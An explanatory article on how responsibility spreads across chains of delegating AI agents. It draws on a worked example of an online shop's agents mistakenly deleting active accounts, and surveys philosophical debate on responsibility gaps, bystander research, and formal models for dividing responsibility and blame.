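# Simulating How Accountability Diffuses When AI Agents Delegate to Other Agents

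## Delegation, accountability and responsibility gaps

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal. It can search files, write and run code, send messages, or hand part of its work to another agent. A pipeline is a set of agents that pass tasks and results to one another to produce one outcome. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from the person who set the task to the agent that finally acts. When a pipeline causes harm, it is often unclear who is responsible. Philosophers and political scientists studied two versions of this problem before such pipelines existed, one about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict and one about large organisations. Computer scientists have since tried to model the problem, partly to predict when no one will be responsible.

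### A software change that goes wrong

In an invented case, an employee of an online shop asks a planning agent to change the shop's software so that it deletes the accounts of customers who have not logged in for two years. The planner tells a coding agent to write a routine that deletes accounts more than two years old. The coder writes one that uses the date each customer joined, then asks a testing agent to confirm that it deletes older accounts and spares newer ones. The routine passes the tests. A human reviewer who has not seen the original request sees the test results and approves the change. That night, the shop loses the accounts of long-standing customers who still log in.

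The damage began with a paraphrase, and every later agent did what the one before had asked. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, describes the same kind of wear in chains of robots. A patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse, the nurse passes the delivery of medicine to a pharmacy robot, and that robot passes the job of giving it to a bedside robot with no access to what the patient said or wanted. Each robot's reading of its instructions may be reasonable while the sum goes beyond anything the patient agreed to. (Haklidir offers this as a conceptual framework and has not tried it on working robots.)

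A party can be responsible for an outcome in at least four senses. In the shop, different parties are responsible for the lost accounts in different senses.

By the usual test, a party caused an outcome if it would not have happened without that party's act or omission. The planner, the coder and the reviewer all caused the loss by this test. The testing agent did too, if a trial on an old account still in use would have stopped the release. The employee who made the request also meets the test, so the test alone cannot show who is to blame.

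The reviewer could certainly have prevented the loss by refusing approval, whereas the testing agent could only have raised an alarm and relied on others to heed it. But the reviewer did not know what was wrong with the change, because only the employee and the planner had seen the original wording.

A duty to prevent harm comes from roles and instructions. The shop's rules require the reviewer to check changes before release, but nobody had assigned the testing agent to check whether the coder's description matched what the employee wanted. A colleague who happens to open the file may have the power to prevent harm without a duty to do so, while a reviewer who must check four hundred changes a day has the duty but very little power.

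Accountability is having to answer for the outcome. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) surveyed definitions from several disciplines and found that they share a core relation, in which one party gives an account to another who asks for it and judges it. The process has three phases. The first party reports, the two debate the report, and the second reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. The reviewer can go through all three phases with an employer. The coding agent can supply a log and reply to questions, but it is much less clear what a sanction would do to it. Cranefield and Oren think designers could build agents that give accounts, demand them from other agents and improve as a result, though so far they offer a research agenda.

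### Gaps and many hands

A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no one meets the conditions for being responsible. The philosophical debate about such gaps in AI goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that responsibility requires control. People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the operator, who is then responsible for what the machine does unless it fails to run as specified, in which case the maker is responsible. This division doesn't work for machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The lift had been adjusting its own program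 to the building's traffic, and its manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the wait.

Accidents that are nobody's fault are not new. Matthias notes that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and accepts the loss. He worried that learning machines would make such cases more common just as people came to depend on the machines.

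This only partly fits the shop. The accounts would still have been lost if its agents had learned nothing since their release, because the fault lay in how several parties had divided the work. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson argues that blaming the person at the top distorts the notion of responsibility, as does blaming the whole group. Thompson would instead ask whether each person's conduct was a cause, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

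Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that anyone who accepts the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" from one member of an organisation may have to accept it from all of them, and then no one is responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it specifically, provided they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. The shop's reviewer therefore has a rather weak excuse if aware that agents paraphrase one another. Thompson concedes, however, that in the largest disasters the harm exceeds what the individuals involved can fairly be held responsible for, even together. The proposed remedy is to appoint independent, well-informed overseers in advance, who are in charge of the organisation's structure and will answer for it if there is another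 disaster.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who speak of a single responsibility gap are conflating several. A culpability gap opens when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, because no one could reasonably have predicted or avoided the harm. A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain to one another why something happened, as when the reviewer cannot explain the deletion to an angry customer. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot give a public forum the explanations they owe it, as could happen if the shop were a benefits office and a private contractor kept the workings of the agents secret. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when people are unaware of their duty to prevent it, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. Closing one gap may leave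 another open. A complete log of the agents' messages would let the reviewer explain the deletion, but it might also show that everyone involved had a good excuse.

### The case against worrying

Several philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a real problem. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) describes an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without checking for risks. The vehicle injures bystanders, and the engineer is plainly to blame even though nobody could have predicted its exact behaviour. A machine's autonomy therefore does not excuse carelessness or malice, and a gap can arise only where people took due care. Königs asks those who believe in gaps to identify such cases. If careless people can still be blamed, there is no basis for the most common fear about gaps, which is that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care.

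Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that people should worry instead about control gaps, in which a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

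*"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne's reply to Königs, argues that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no sense. The dispute is largely about how to define the term. Königs had already acknowledged that some people define gaps as problematic, and said that under their definition his claim would simply be that gaps do not exist.

A more serious limit for pipelines is that Königs sets aside the problem of many hands. In the example, one person designs, programs and operates the vehicle so that the problem doesn't arise, though Königs expects some of the findings to carry over. Some surely do, since there is no gap if the shop's reviewer approved the change without reading it. But the argument depends on a settled idea of due care. Earlier sceptics had compared failures of AI to the collapse of a well-built bridge, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci objected that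 the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as builders do for bridges. Until it is settled how much a reviewer must read when three agents have each reported success, nobody can say whether the lost accounts are a gap or ordinary negligence.

### Diffusion of responsibility

The term "diffusion of responsibility" comes from social psychology. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tried to explain why, according to the New York Times, 38 people had watched a murder from their apartments without calling the police. They suspected that the presence of others was part of the reason. The duty to help and the blame for not helping spread over everyone present, and a person who cannot see what the others are doing may assume that one of them has already acted.

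In Darley and Latané's experiment, each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about personal problems. The other voices she heard were all recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people she believed were listening, and timed how long she took to leave the room for help. They compared group sizes using data from 52 women.

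| Other bystanders the student believed present | Students | Reported before the victim's voice stopped | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Of those who believed four others were also listening, 62% ever did. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

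Although each bystander was less likely to help when others were present, the victim's overall chance of getting help by the end of the seizure barely changed. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of *n* bystanders helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is each bystander's chance of helping. With the table's percentages, the formula gives the victim about an 85% chance of help with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. But help came more slowly when there were more bystanders. After 45 seconds, the chance of help was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five. The formula also assumes that bystanders act independently, which may well be false of several agents built on the same language model.

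Computer scientists use the phrase differently. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. The paper calls it diffusion when two or more agents are responsible in this sense, and a gap when none is. Suppose the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it, and both do. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible.

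This is formal diffusion, in which two or more parties each count as responsible for the same outcome under a stated definition. Jiang and Naumov's definition is one of several. Behavioural diffusion, which Darley and Latané measured, occurs when an agent in a group fails to check for or fix a harm that it would have dealt with alone. Either can occur without the other. The shop's coder could have used the date of the last login, and the reviewer could have refused approval, so both are formally responsible even if each took as much care as it would have taken alone. The testing agent is not formally responsible, because others may ignore its warnings and no action it could take would have guaranteed that the harm was prevented. But if it runs fewer tests because a reviewer comes after it, that is behavioural diffusion. Jiang and Naumov call diffusion an underlying cause of the bystander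 effect, but their paper is a work of logic and reports no observations of how people or programs behave. Experiments on language-model agents are needed to find out whether they take less care when they work in groups.

### What it would take to predict a gap

An agent-based model simulates many individual decision-makers who follow set rules, and the modeller observes what the group does. A network model represents the parties as points and the hand-offs between them as lines, and the modeller studies how the pattern affects the outcome. For example, the modeller might test whether one reviewer at the end of twenty delegation chains lets through more errors than twenty reviewers with one chain each. A simulation can combine both kinds of model.

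A simplified version of the shop, with made-up figures, illustrates the idea. Suppose the testing agent and the reviewer would each catch 80% of dangerous changes alone. If they work independently and stay equally careful, together they catch 96%. Now suppose that knowing about the other makes each catch only 50%. Together they then catch 75%, less than either would catch alone. But the example assumes this drop, so it is not evidence that agents or reviewers actually become less careful.

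Predicting a responsibility gap requires more than predicting harm. The modeller would have to say beforehand which pipeline, under which circumstances, will produce a harm for which no one meets the conditions of responsibility, and then validate that forecast against cases not used to build the model. A simulation can estimate how often harm gets through, but the modeller has to supply the moral or legal standard for what counts as enough knowledge, control or care. Matthias made a related point that knowing 97% of the lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not settle who is responsible for the bad ride.

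A reliable forecast would also make it harder for managers to deny responsibility for the harm it predicts. Under Thompson's standard, executives are responsible if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable. A manager who has read that a pipeline lets through one dangerous change in four, and runs it anyway, can no longer claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

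## Formal theory: dividing responsibility along a delegation chain

A simulation of the shop can record that the coder used the wrong date and that the reviewer approved the change. The modeller also needs a rule for deciding from those events who is responsible. Logicians and computer scientists have proposed several. Some rules give each party a numerical degree of responsibility, and others only classify each party as responsible or not.

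A slightly larger shop makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose it has two human reviewers, who look at each change one after the other. The coder's faulty routine reaches them, both miss the error, and both approve. If one refusal is enough to stop a release, either reviewer could have saved the accounts. If a release goes ahead unless both refuse, neither could have done so alone. (Requiring two refusals may sound odd, but a company tired of false alarms might well do it.)

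### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The usual test of whether an act caused an outcome fails when a candidate wins an election 11–0. Changing any single vote would not have changed the result, so by that test nobody caused the victory. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first published in 2004) instead counts how many other things would have to change before the act made a difference. If the smallest such number is *k*, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1).

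In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the score 6–5, where any one vote for the winner decides the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an election that ends 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

The same count works for the reviewers. If one refusal stops a release, the loss needed both approvals, so each reviewer has a degree of 1, even though the other also failed. If stopping a release takes two refusals, one refusal would have mattered only if the other reviewer had also refused, so *k* is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. The coder has a degree of 1 under either policy, since using the right date would have prevented the loss. The three degrees add up to 3 under the first policy and 2 under the second, so they are not shares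 of a whole.

The count is awkward to use for keeping reviewers careful. If the shop hired ten reviewers and required all ten to refuse a change to block it, the shop would be much less safe, yet each reviewer would have a degree of only 1/10 when they all approved a bad change.

The formal definition describes a situation with variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. An act is a cause if the modeller can set the other variables so that the outcome changes when the act changes and stays the same otherwise. With the act unchanged, the outcome must also stay the same if the modeller resets variables on the path between act and outcome to their actual values. *k* is the number of variables that the modeller had to change from their actual values.

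An agent's degree of responsibility can depend on which variables the modeller includes. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. If the model has variables only for the two throws, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also has variables for whether each rock hits, Billy's throw is not a cause at all. Suzy's degree is then 1, or 1/2 if the modeller rules out a miss by Billy, who is a perfect shot. The same problem could easily arise in a pipeline. If a simulation records that two agents each issued a command to delete an account, but not which command took effect, it will divide responsibility between them.

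Degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations a person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

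Suppose a shop has one reviewer, who believes that 2% of changes differ from what the employee asked for. The approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the lost accounts, but a degree of blame of only 0.02. If the reviewer should have known that agents garble one request in five, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.2. The formula works with either figure. Chockler and Halpern point out that a lawyer suing a doctor over a drug's side effects would argue for what the doctor should have known, and that legal theories differ over which beliefs count. For the coding agent, it is far from clear what beliefs to put into the formula.

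They also concede that American courts often do not use degrees of responsibility. One wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury, and if Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full cost from Suzy. The definitions also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement.

Finding an agent's degree of responsibility can take a lot of computation, because it may require searching many combinations of changes. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) showed how to apply the definitions to a plan that several agents carry out together, and proved that the computation is fast for many such plans. A delegation pipeline is much like a team plan, so this result is encouraging for simulations of delegation.

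### The power to prevent harm

Under Jiang and Naumov's rule, a party is responsible for an outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, apply this idea to multi-step decisions. They draw the process as a tree, where one party chooses at each branching point and each end point has an outcome.

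The modeller works backwards from the end points to find which outcomes each party could have guaranteed. At a point where a party makes the choice, it can guarantee an outcome if at least one branch leads to a point from which it can guarantee that outcome. At a point where somebody else chooses, every branch must lead to such a point. A party is responsible for the final outcome if, at some point on the path actually taken, it could have guaranteed a different one. Formal diffusion occurs at an end point where two or more parties are responsible, and a gap occurs where nobody is.

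Naumov and Tao's main example is the American veto. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

They prove that the only way to avoid diffusion is to let one party make the whole decision. With two parties, one must be a "dictator", able from the start to guarantee any possible outcome. With more than two, the process must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every path reaches a point where one party can choose freely among all the outcomes. Having a dictator does not always prevent diffusion, however. In the veto example, Congress is a dictator because it can kill a bill or override a veto, but diffusion still occurs.

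The proof begins by shrinking the tree to the smallest one that preserves what each party can guarantee. Suppose that in this tree one party chooses between two branches and another party makes the final choice on each. If the harm is possible only on the left branch, the first party can prevent it by going right, and the last party can prevent it on the left by choosing another outcome, so both are responsible if it happens. Avoiding diffusion therefore requires that earlier choices never rule out an outcome, which leaves the last party free to choose among all of them. If there are only two parties, they are in effect competing to be the one who chooses last. In a finite game of this kind, one player can always force a win, so that player is a dictator from the start.

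The theorem implies that the original shop cannot remove the diffusion between its coder and its reviewer by rearranging who checks whom, as long as each party's choice still matters. But it assumes that everyone knows what the earlier parties did, which was not true of the shop's reviewer. The rule also ignores the drawbacks of preventing an error. A reviewer could block every faulty change by refusing all changes, so under the rule even a very careful reviewer would be responsible for each error that got through.

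The order in which people act can also affect who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov imagine a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, who will be disqualified unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour. Suppose all three pick different colours. If they chose independently, nobody could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chose first, each man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If she chose last, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched one of them. A pipeline designer might similarly put the agent that can reconcile the others' work at the end.

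But in some cases no ordering helps, such as when the two reviewers must both refuse in order to block the release. The first reviewer to approve made the release certain but could not have stopped it alone, and by the time the other looked at the change, it was too late. Neither could have guaranteed that the accounts were safe, so neither is responsible.

Avoiding gaps also tends to concentrate power. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier choices, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that the processes without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships. An elected dictatorship has no gap because one party could have chosen either answer and is therefore responsible for the one it chose. The result covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. If the shop's coder uses the right date, nobody could have guaranteed that accounts would be lost, so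 by this definition nobody is responsible for their being safe. The result fails when there is a third possible answer, because one party may be able to block each answer without being able to impose any of them, which makes it responsible whatever happens.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) tries to close some gaps by adding another form of responsibility. Its example is the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. Thirty years later, his lawyer petitioned for clemency. A state board could deny the petition, which would keep Beach in prison, or recommend it to the governor, who could then grant or refuse it. If the board denied it, the strategy rule would hold nobody responsible for his imprisonment, because the governor would have had no say and the board could not have guaranteed his release without the governor's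 approval.

That seems wrong, since the board would have decided the outcome. Shi therefore also holds a party responsible for "seeing to" an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, never lost that ability, and made the choice that removed the last alternative. A board that denied the petition would meet all three conditions. So would the first of the two reviewers, whose approval makes the release certain when blocking it requires both to refuse.

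Shi proves that if only two parties are involved and the outcome was not inevitable, at least one of them is always responsible in one of the two senses. One of them must have removed the last alternative. If that party could guarantee the outcome throughout, it saw to it. If at some point it could not, the other party could then have guaranteed the opposite, because one player can always force the result in a finite two-player game where both see every move.

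With three parties, a gap can return. In December 2014, Montana legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency without the board. Had the legislature rejected it and the board then denied the petition, nobody would have been responsible in either sense. The board could no longer guarantee from the start that Beach would stay in prison, since the legislature might have bypassed it. But the legislature could have prevented the gap by passing the bill, because the governor would then have been responsible for whatever happened to Beach. Shi calls this responsibility for the gap, and suggests that managers who assign tasks and bodies that set rules often have it. (The Montana House did approve the bill, and the governor granted Beach clemency in 2015.)

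The shop has the same structure if a manager first decides how many refusals it takes to stop a release. Suppose the manager requires two and the first reviewer approves the faulty change. The first reviewer did not see to it that the loss happened, because at the start the manager could still have given the second reviewer the power to stop it. The manager could not have guaranteed that the accounts were safe, because both reviewers might have approved under any policy. Nobody is therefore responsible for the loss, but the manager is responsible for the gap, because if one refusal had been enough, both reviewers would have been responsible for any loss.

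A gap can itself have nobody responsible for it, which Shi calls a second-order gap, and the same can happen at higher orders. These higher-order gaps eventually disappear. As long as some end points have no gap, some party had a choice between a branch that was certain to avoid a gap and one that was not. If that party took the risky branch and a gap followed, it is responsible for the gap. Each higher order therefore has at least one fewer end point with a gap, until there are none. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives a tighter limit for sequential decisions, proving that a process with at most *d* agents has no gap of order *d*. In practice, this may mean tracing responsibility far back, to people who had very little to do with the harm.

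A modeller who has drawn the whole tree can check it for gaps quickly, but thirty agents with two options each have more than a billion combinations of choices. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a short formula describes the process instead, there is in general no efficient way to check for gaps or diffusion, even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order. Large simulations may therefore have to sample runs, and could miss a rare gap.

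### Following authority down the chain

Neither approach accounts for how much authority each party handed over. In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) represents this with a delegation degree, the fraction, from 0 to 1, of decision-making authority that passes to the next agent. At 0 the agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. The aim is for a system to learn to delegate less when the risks are higher, but Sun also uses the degrees to divide accountability after something goes wrong.

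Each agent's accountability weight is the fraction of the original authority that reaches it, multiplied by the fraction of that authority it keeps. If αᵢ is the fraction of its delegator's authority that agent *i* receives, the weight of agent *j* is α₁ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁). The last agent keeps everything that reaches it.

Suppose the shop's employee delegates to the planner at 0.9, the planner to the coder at 0.8, and the coder to the testing agent at 0.5. The planner's weight is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The coder's is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the testing agent's is also 0.36.

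These weights add up to 0.9, although Sun's lemma states that they always add up to 1. The missing 0.1 is what the employee kept, for which the definition has no term. In the printed proof, the sum starts from 1 where it should start from the first delegation degree, so the lemma is true only if the original delegator gives everything away. Adding a weight of 1 − α₁ for the delegator repairs it. The mistake matters because the party left out is the one at the top of the chain, who in most cases is a person. (Sun's text also describes each degree as belonging to the agent that gives authority, whereas the formula makes sense only if it belongs to the agent that receives it.)

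A harder problem to fix is that an agent has a weight of zero if it passes on all the authority it receives, so an agent could escape accountability by delegating more. If the planner hands the whole job to the coder, the planner's share drops to zero and the coder and the testing agent have 0.45 each, even though the damage began with the planner's paraphrase. The weights depend only on how much authority the agents delegate, so they would be the same if the planner had passed on the request word for word and the coder had misread it.

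Sun also proves an upper limit on any one agent's weight, but it is very loose. For the chain above, the limit is 0.999, while the largest weight is 0.36. Sun has published a plan for experiments but no results. One planned test would generate 10,000 random chains and check that none breaks the limit. This would test the algebra, but not whether the weights match anyone's view of who is to blame.

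Contracts could divide liability differently, for instance by making one agent liable for everything further down the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls this a liability firebreak. Any method of dividing liability requires knowing who delegated to whom. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows one agent calling an outside service but not that another agent had assigned it the task. The paper calls tracing the actual cause through such chains a largely open problem.

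### Blame as lost performance

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines a team's inefficiency as the difference between the expected reward of the best possible joint behaviour and that of the agents' actual behaviour. For each group of agents, it calculates how much of this loss the group could have avoided by acting differently while everyone else behaved as before. It then compares five ways of assigning blame based on these figures.

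Marginal contribution assigns an agent blame for whatever it could have avoided alone. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have avoided. The Shapley value, a standard tool for dividing costs, is the improvement from an agent's switch to better behaviour when agents switch one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The Banzhaf index averages over all possible groups instead. The paper's own method, average participation, splits what each group could have avoided equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages the results across groups.

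One of the two simulated environments shows how much the methods differ. Four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. At each step, the team earns a point if enough agents choose the lower path and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper path. The table shows the total blame each method assigns, as a percentage of the team's inefficiency. The figures follow from the formulas and fit the pattern that Triantafyllou and colleagues report.

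| Method | One agent must switch | Two must switch | Three must switch | All four must switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Max-efficient rationality | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Banzhaf index | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |

If any one of the four agents could have prevented the entire loss, marginal contribution assigns the full loss to each of them. It assigns no responsibility to anyone when success requires two agents, because no agent could have improved the outcome alone. Only the Shapley value always divides exactly the full loss among the agents.

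The Shapley value did worse in the other environment, a grid with dangerous squares. One agent steers, and a second can override it, with a penalty for overriding. The second agent decides when to override using a model of how often the first makes mistakes, and the team does best when that model is accurate. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the second agent received the least blame when its model was accurate, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it could reduce its blame by acting on an inaccurate one. This may be because part of an agent's Shapley value depends on how well the team would have done if its partner had behaved ideally, and an ideal partner needs no overriding. Similarly, a reviewer who slows down because the coder is unreliable would take some blame for delays that a perfect coder would have made unnecessary.

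Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame can divide the whole inefficiency among the agents, blame equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents that make no difference, and also guarantee that an agent never receives more blame for doing better.

They then tested what happens when the investigator has only an estimate of how the agents behave. Treating the best estimate as correct typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The alternative was to give each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, following Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. This never gave anyone too much blame, but it assigned less and less as uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to its full-information result, while marginal contribution and max-efficient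 rationality soon assigned no blame. The paper concludes that there is "no single best choice". Its experiments test the methods against properties the researchers considered desirable, not against how people assign blame.

### One pipeline, different verdicts

The next table applies the rules to the two reviewers only, taking the coder's error as given and counting the lost accounts as a loss of 1. For the accountability weights, it assumes that the first reviewer receives full authority over the release and passes half of it to the second.

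| Rule | One refusal stops the release | Both must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Could have prevented the loss | Both responsible | Neither responsible |
| Could have prevented it or saw to it | Both responsible | First reviewer responsible |
| Accountability weight | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Marginal contribution | 1 each | 0 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 in total, split in any way | 0 each |
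| Shapley value or Banzhaf index | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Average participation | 1/2 each | 1/6 each |

When both must refuse, three of the rules assign neither reviewer any responsibility or blame, one assigns it only to the first reviewer, and the others divide it equally. The reviewers did the same thing in every case. Accountability weights, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index do not distinguish between the two policies, although only one policy would have let either reviewer save the accounts alone.

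Some rules can never produce a gap, because they always leave somebody to hold responsible. The Shapley value always distributes the whole loss, and Sun's weights, once corrected, always add up to 1. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) deliberately avoids gaps too, by proposing a table of scores from 0 to 1 for each party, each harm and each dimension of responsibility. When the record of what happened is incomplete, the scores fall back on a list of the parties involved. This ensures that somebody is named, but does little to show whether that person had enough knowledge or control to be fairly held responsible.

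A modeller can also make a responsibility gap appear or disappear by changing who is included in the model, even if the agents and reviewers do exactly the same things. Under Shi's rule, when both reviewers must refuse, the first is responsible for the loss if the model leaves out the manager who set the policy, but nobody is responsible if the model includes the manager.

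## Threshold models: when no one can be held responsible

Under the rules described so far, a responsibility gap can open or close depending on how the modeller sets up the case. Two models from 2026 are used to argue for a stronger claim, that beyond a certain point nobody can properly hold individuals responsible under any rule. In one model, that point comes when AI agents become so independent that no one can foresee what they and the people around them will do together. In the other, it comes when agents produce work faster than people can check it.

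### The accountability horizon

The first model represents people and AI agents as a network, with a link from one party to another if the first can influence what the second does. It sets four conditions for a legitimate division of responsibility for a harm among the parties. Only a party whose actions affected the outcome can have a share (attributability). No share can exceed the probability that the party could have assigned to the outcome in advance, given its own action and whatever else it knew (the foreseeability bound). At least one party's share must exceed some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to mean anything (non-vacuity). The shares must add up to 1 (completeness).

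Each AI agent has two scores from 0 to 1 that matter for the threshold. Executive autonomy is the weight of the agent's own policy, as opposed to one that follows human wishes, in its choice of action. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the agent's beliefs that others cannot know. Compound autonomy is the product of the two, so an agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72. Compound autonomy is low if the agent follows instructions closely or if its thinking is easy to read.

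The theorem applies only to networks with a mixed loop, meaning a loop of influence that includes at least one person and one AI agent. The original shop has none, because work passes in one direction from the employee to the reviewer. If the reviewer can send a change back to the coder, the coder, the testing agent and the reviewer form a mixed loop.

The threshold, called the accountability horizon, is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest mixed loop. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. According to the theorem, when every AI agent in a mixed loop has compound autonomy above the threshold, no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions for every type of outcome.

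The proof starts with an outcome that depends only on the members of the smallest loop, so attributability limits the shares to those *n* members.

The next lemma is that every member's foresight is at most 1 − *Λ*, where *Λ* is the lowest compound autonomy. To predict the outcome, a member has to predict what the AI agents in the loop will do, and part of their behaviour comes from their own policies acting on information that others lack.

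The foreseeability bound then limits each member's share to 1 − *Λ*, so the shares of all *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*). Completeness requires a total of 1. If *Λ* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the total is less than 1, and at least a fraction 1 − *n*(1 − *Λ*) of the responsibility is left unassigned. This contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

### A trading firm near the threshold

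The paper that proves the theorem gives the example of a firm where ten traders and compliance officers work with eight trading agents. The smallest mixed loop has three members, so the threshold is 0.667. The agents' lowest compound autonomy is 0.621, so each member can have a share of responsibility of up to 0.379. Three such shares total 1.137, which exceeds the 1 needed to assign full responsibility.

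The paper then moves all the agents' scores a fifth of the way towards 1 and reports a compound autonomy of 0.700. Each share can now be at most 0.3, the three come to 0.9, and 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. (This is slightly too high. Moving two scores a fifth of the way to 1 raises a product of 0.621 to 0.697 at most, which leaves 9%.)

The sharp transition that the paper describes occurs only in the verdict. In a loop of three, the unassigned share of responsibility starts at zero and grows by three percentage points for each 0.01 of extra autonomy, so almost all of the responsibility is still assigned just above the threshold. This is not a responsibility gap in the usual sense, since three parties can each have a share of 0.3.

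If software cannot be responsible for anything, the threshold is much lower. A mixed loop of three contains one or two people. Even in the original firm, which the paper counts as governable, two people could hold at most 0.758 of the responsibility between them and one person at most 0.379, and the rest would have to go to trading agents. If only people can hold shares, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*h* for a loop with *h* people. For one person the threshold is zero, so a single reviewer in a loop with agents of any autonomy could never be fully responsible.

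The threshold also rises as loops get longer. With a compound autonomy of 0.8, a loop of three leaves 40% of the responsibility unassigned, whereas in a loop of five the maximum shares add up to exactly 100%. Oddly, a firm could therefore close the gap by routing the work through two more people who foresee the outcome no better than anyone else. This is the opposite of Thompson's problem of many hands, in which adding people makes responsibility harder to assign.

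One-way pipelines never reach the threshold, and the paper suggests that designers avoid short loops, for instance by not letting agents adapt to a reviewer's responses within the same decision. But the original shop was already a one-way pipeline, so a ban on sending comments back to the coder would not have helped. Its reviewer failed to foresee the loss of the accounts because it never received the employee's request.

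### Three thousand random collectives

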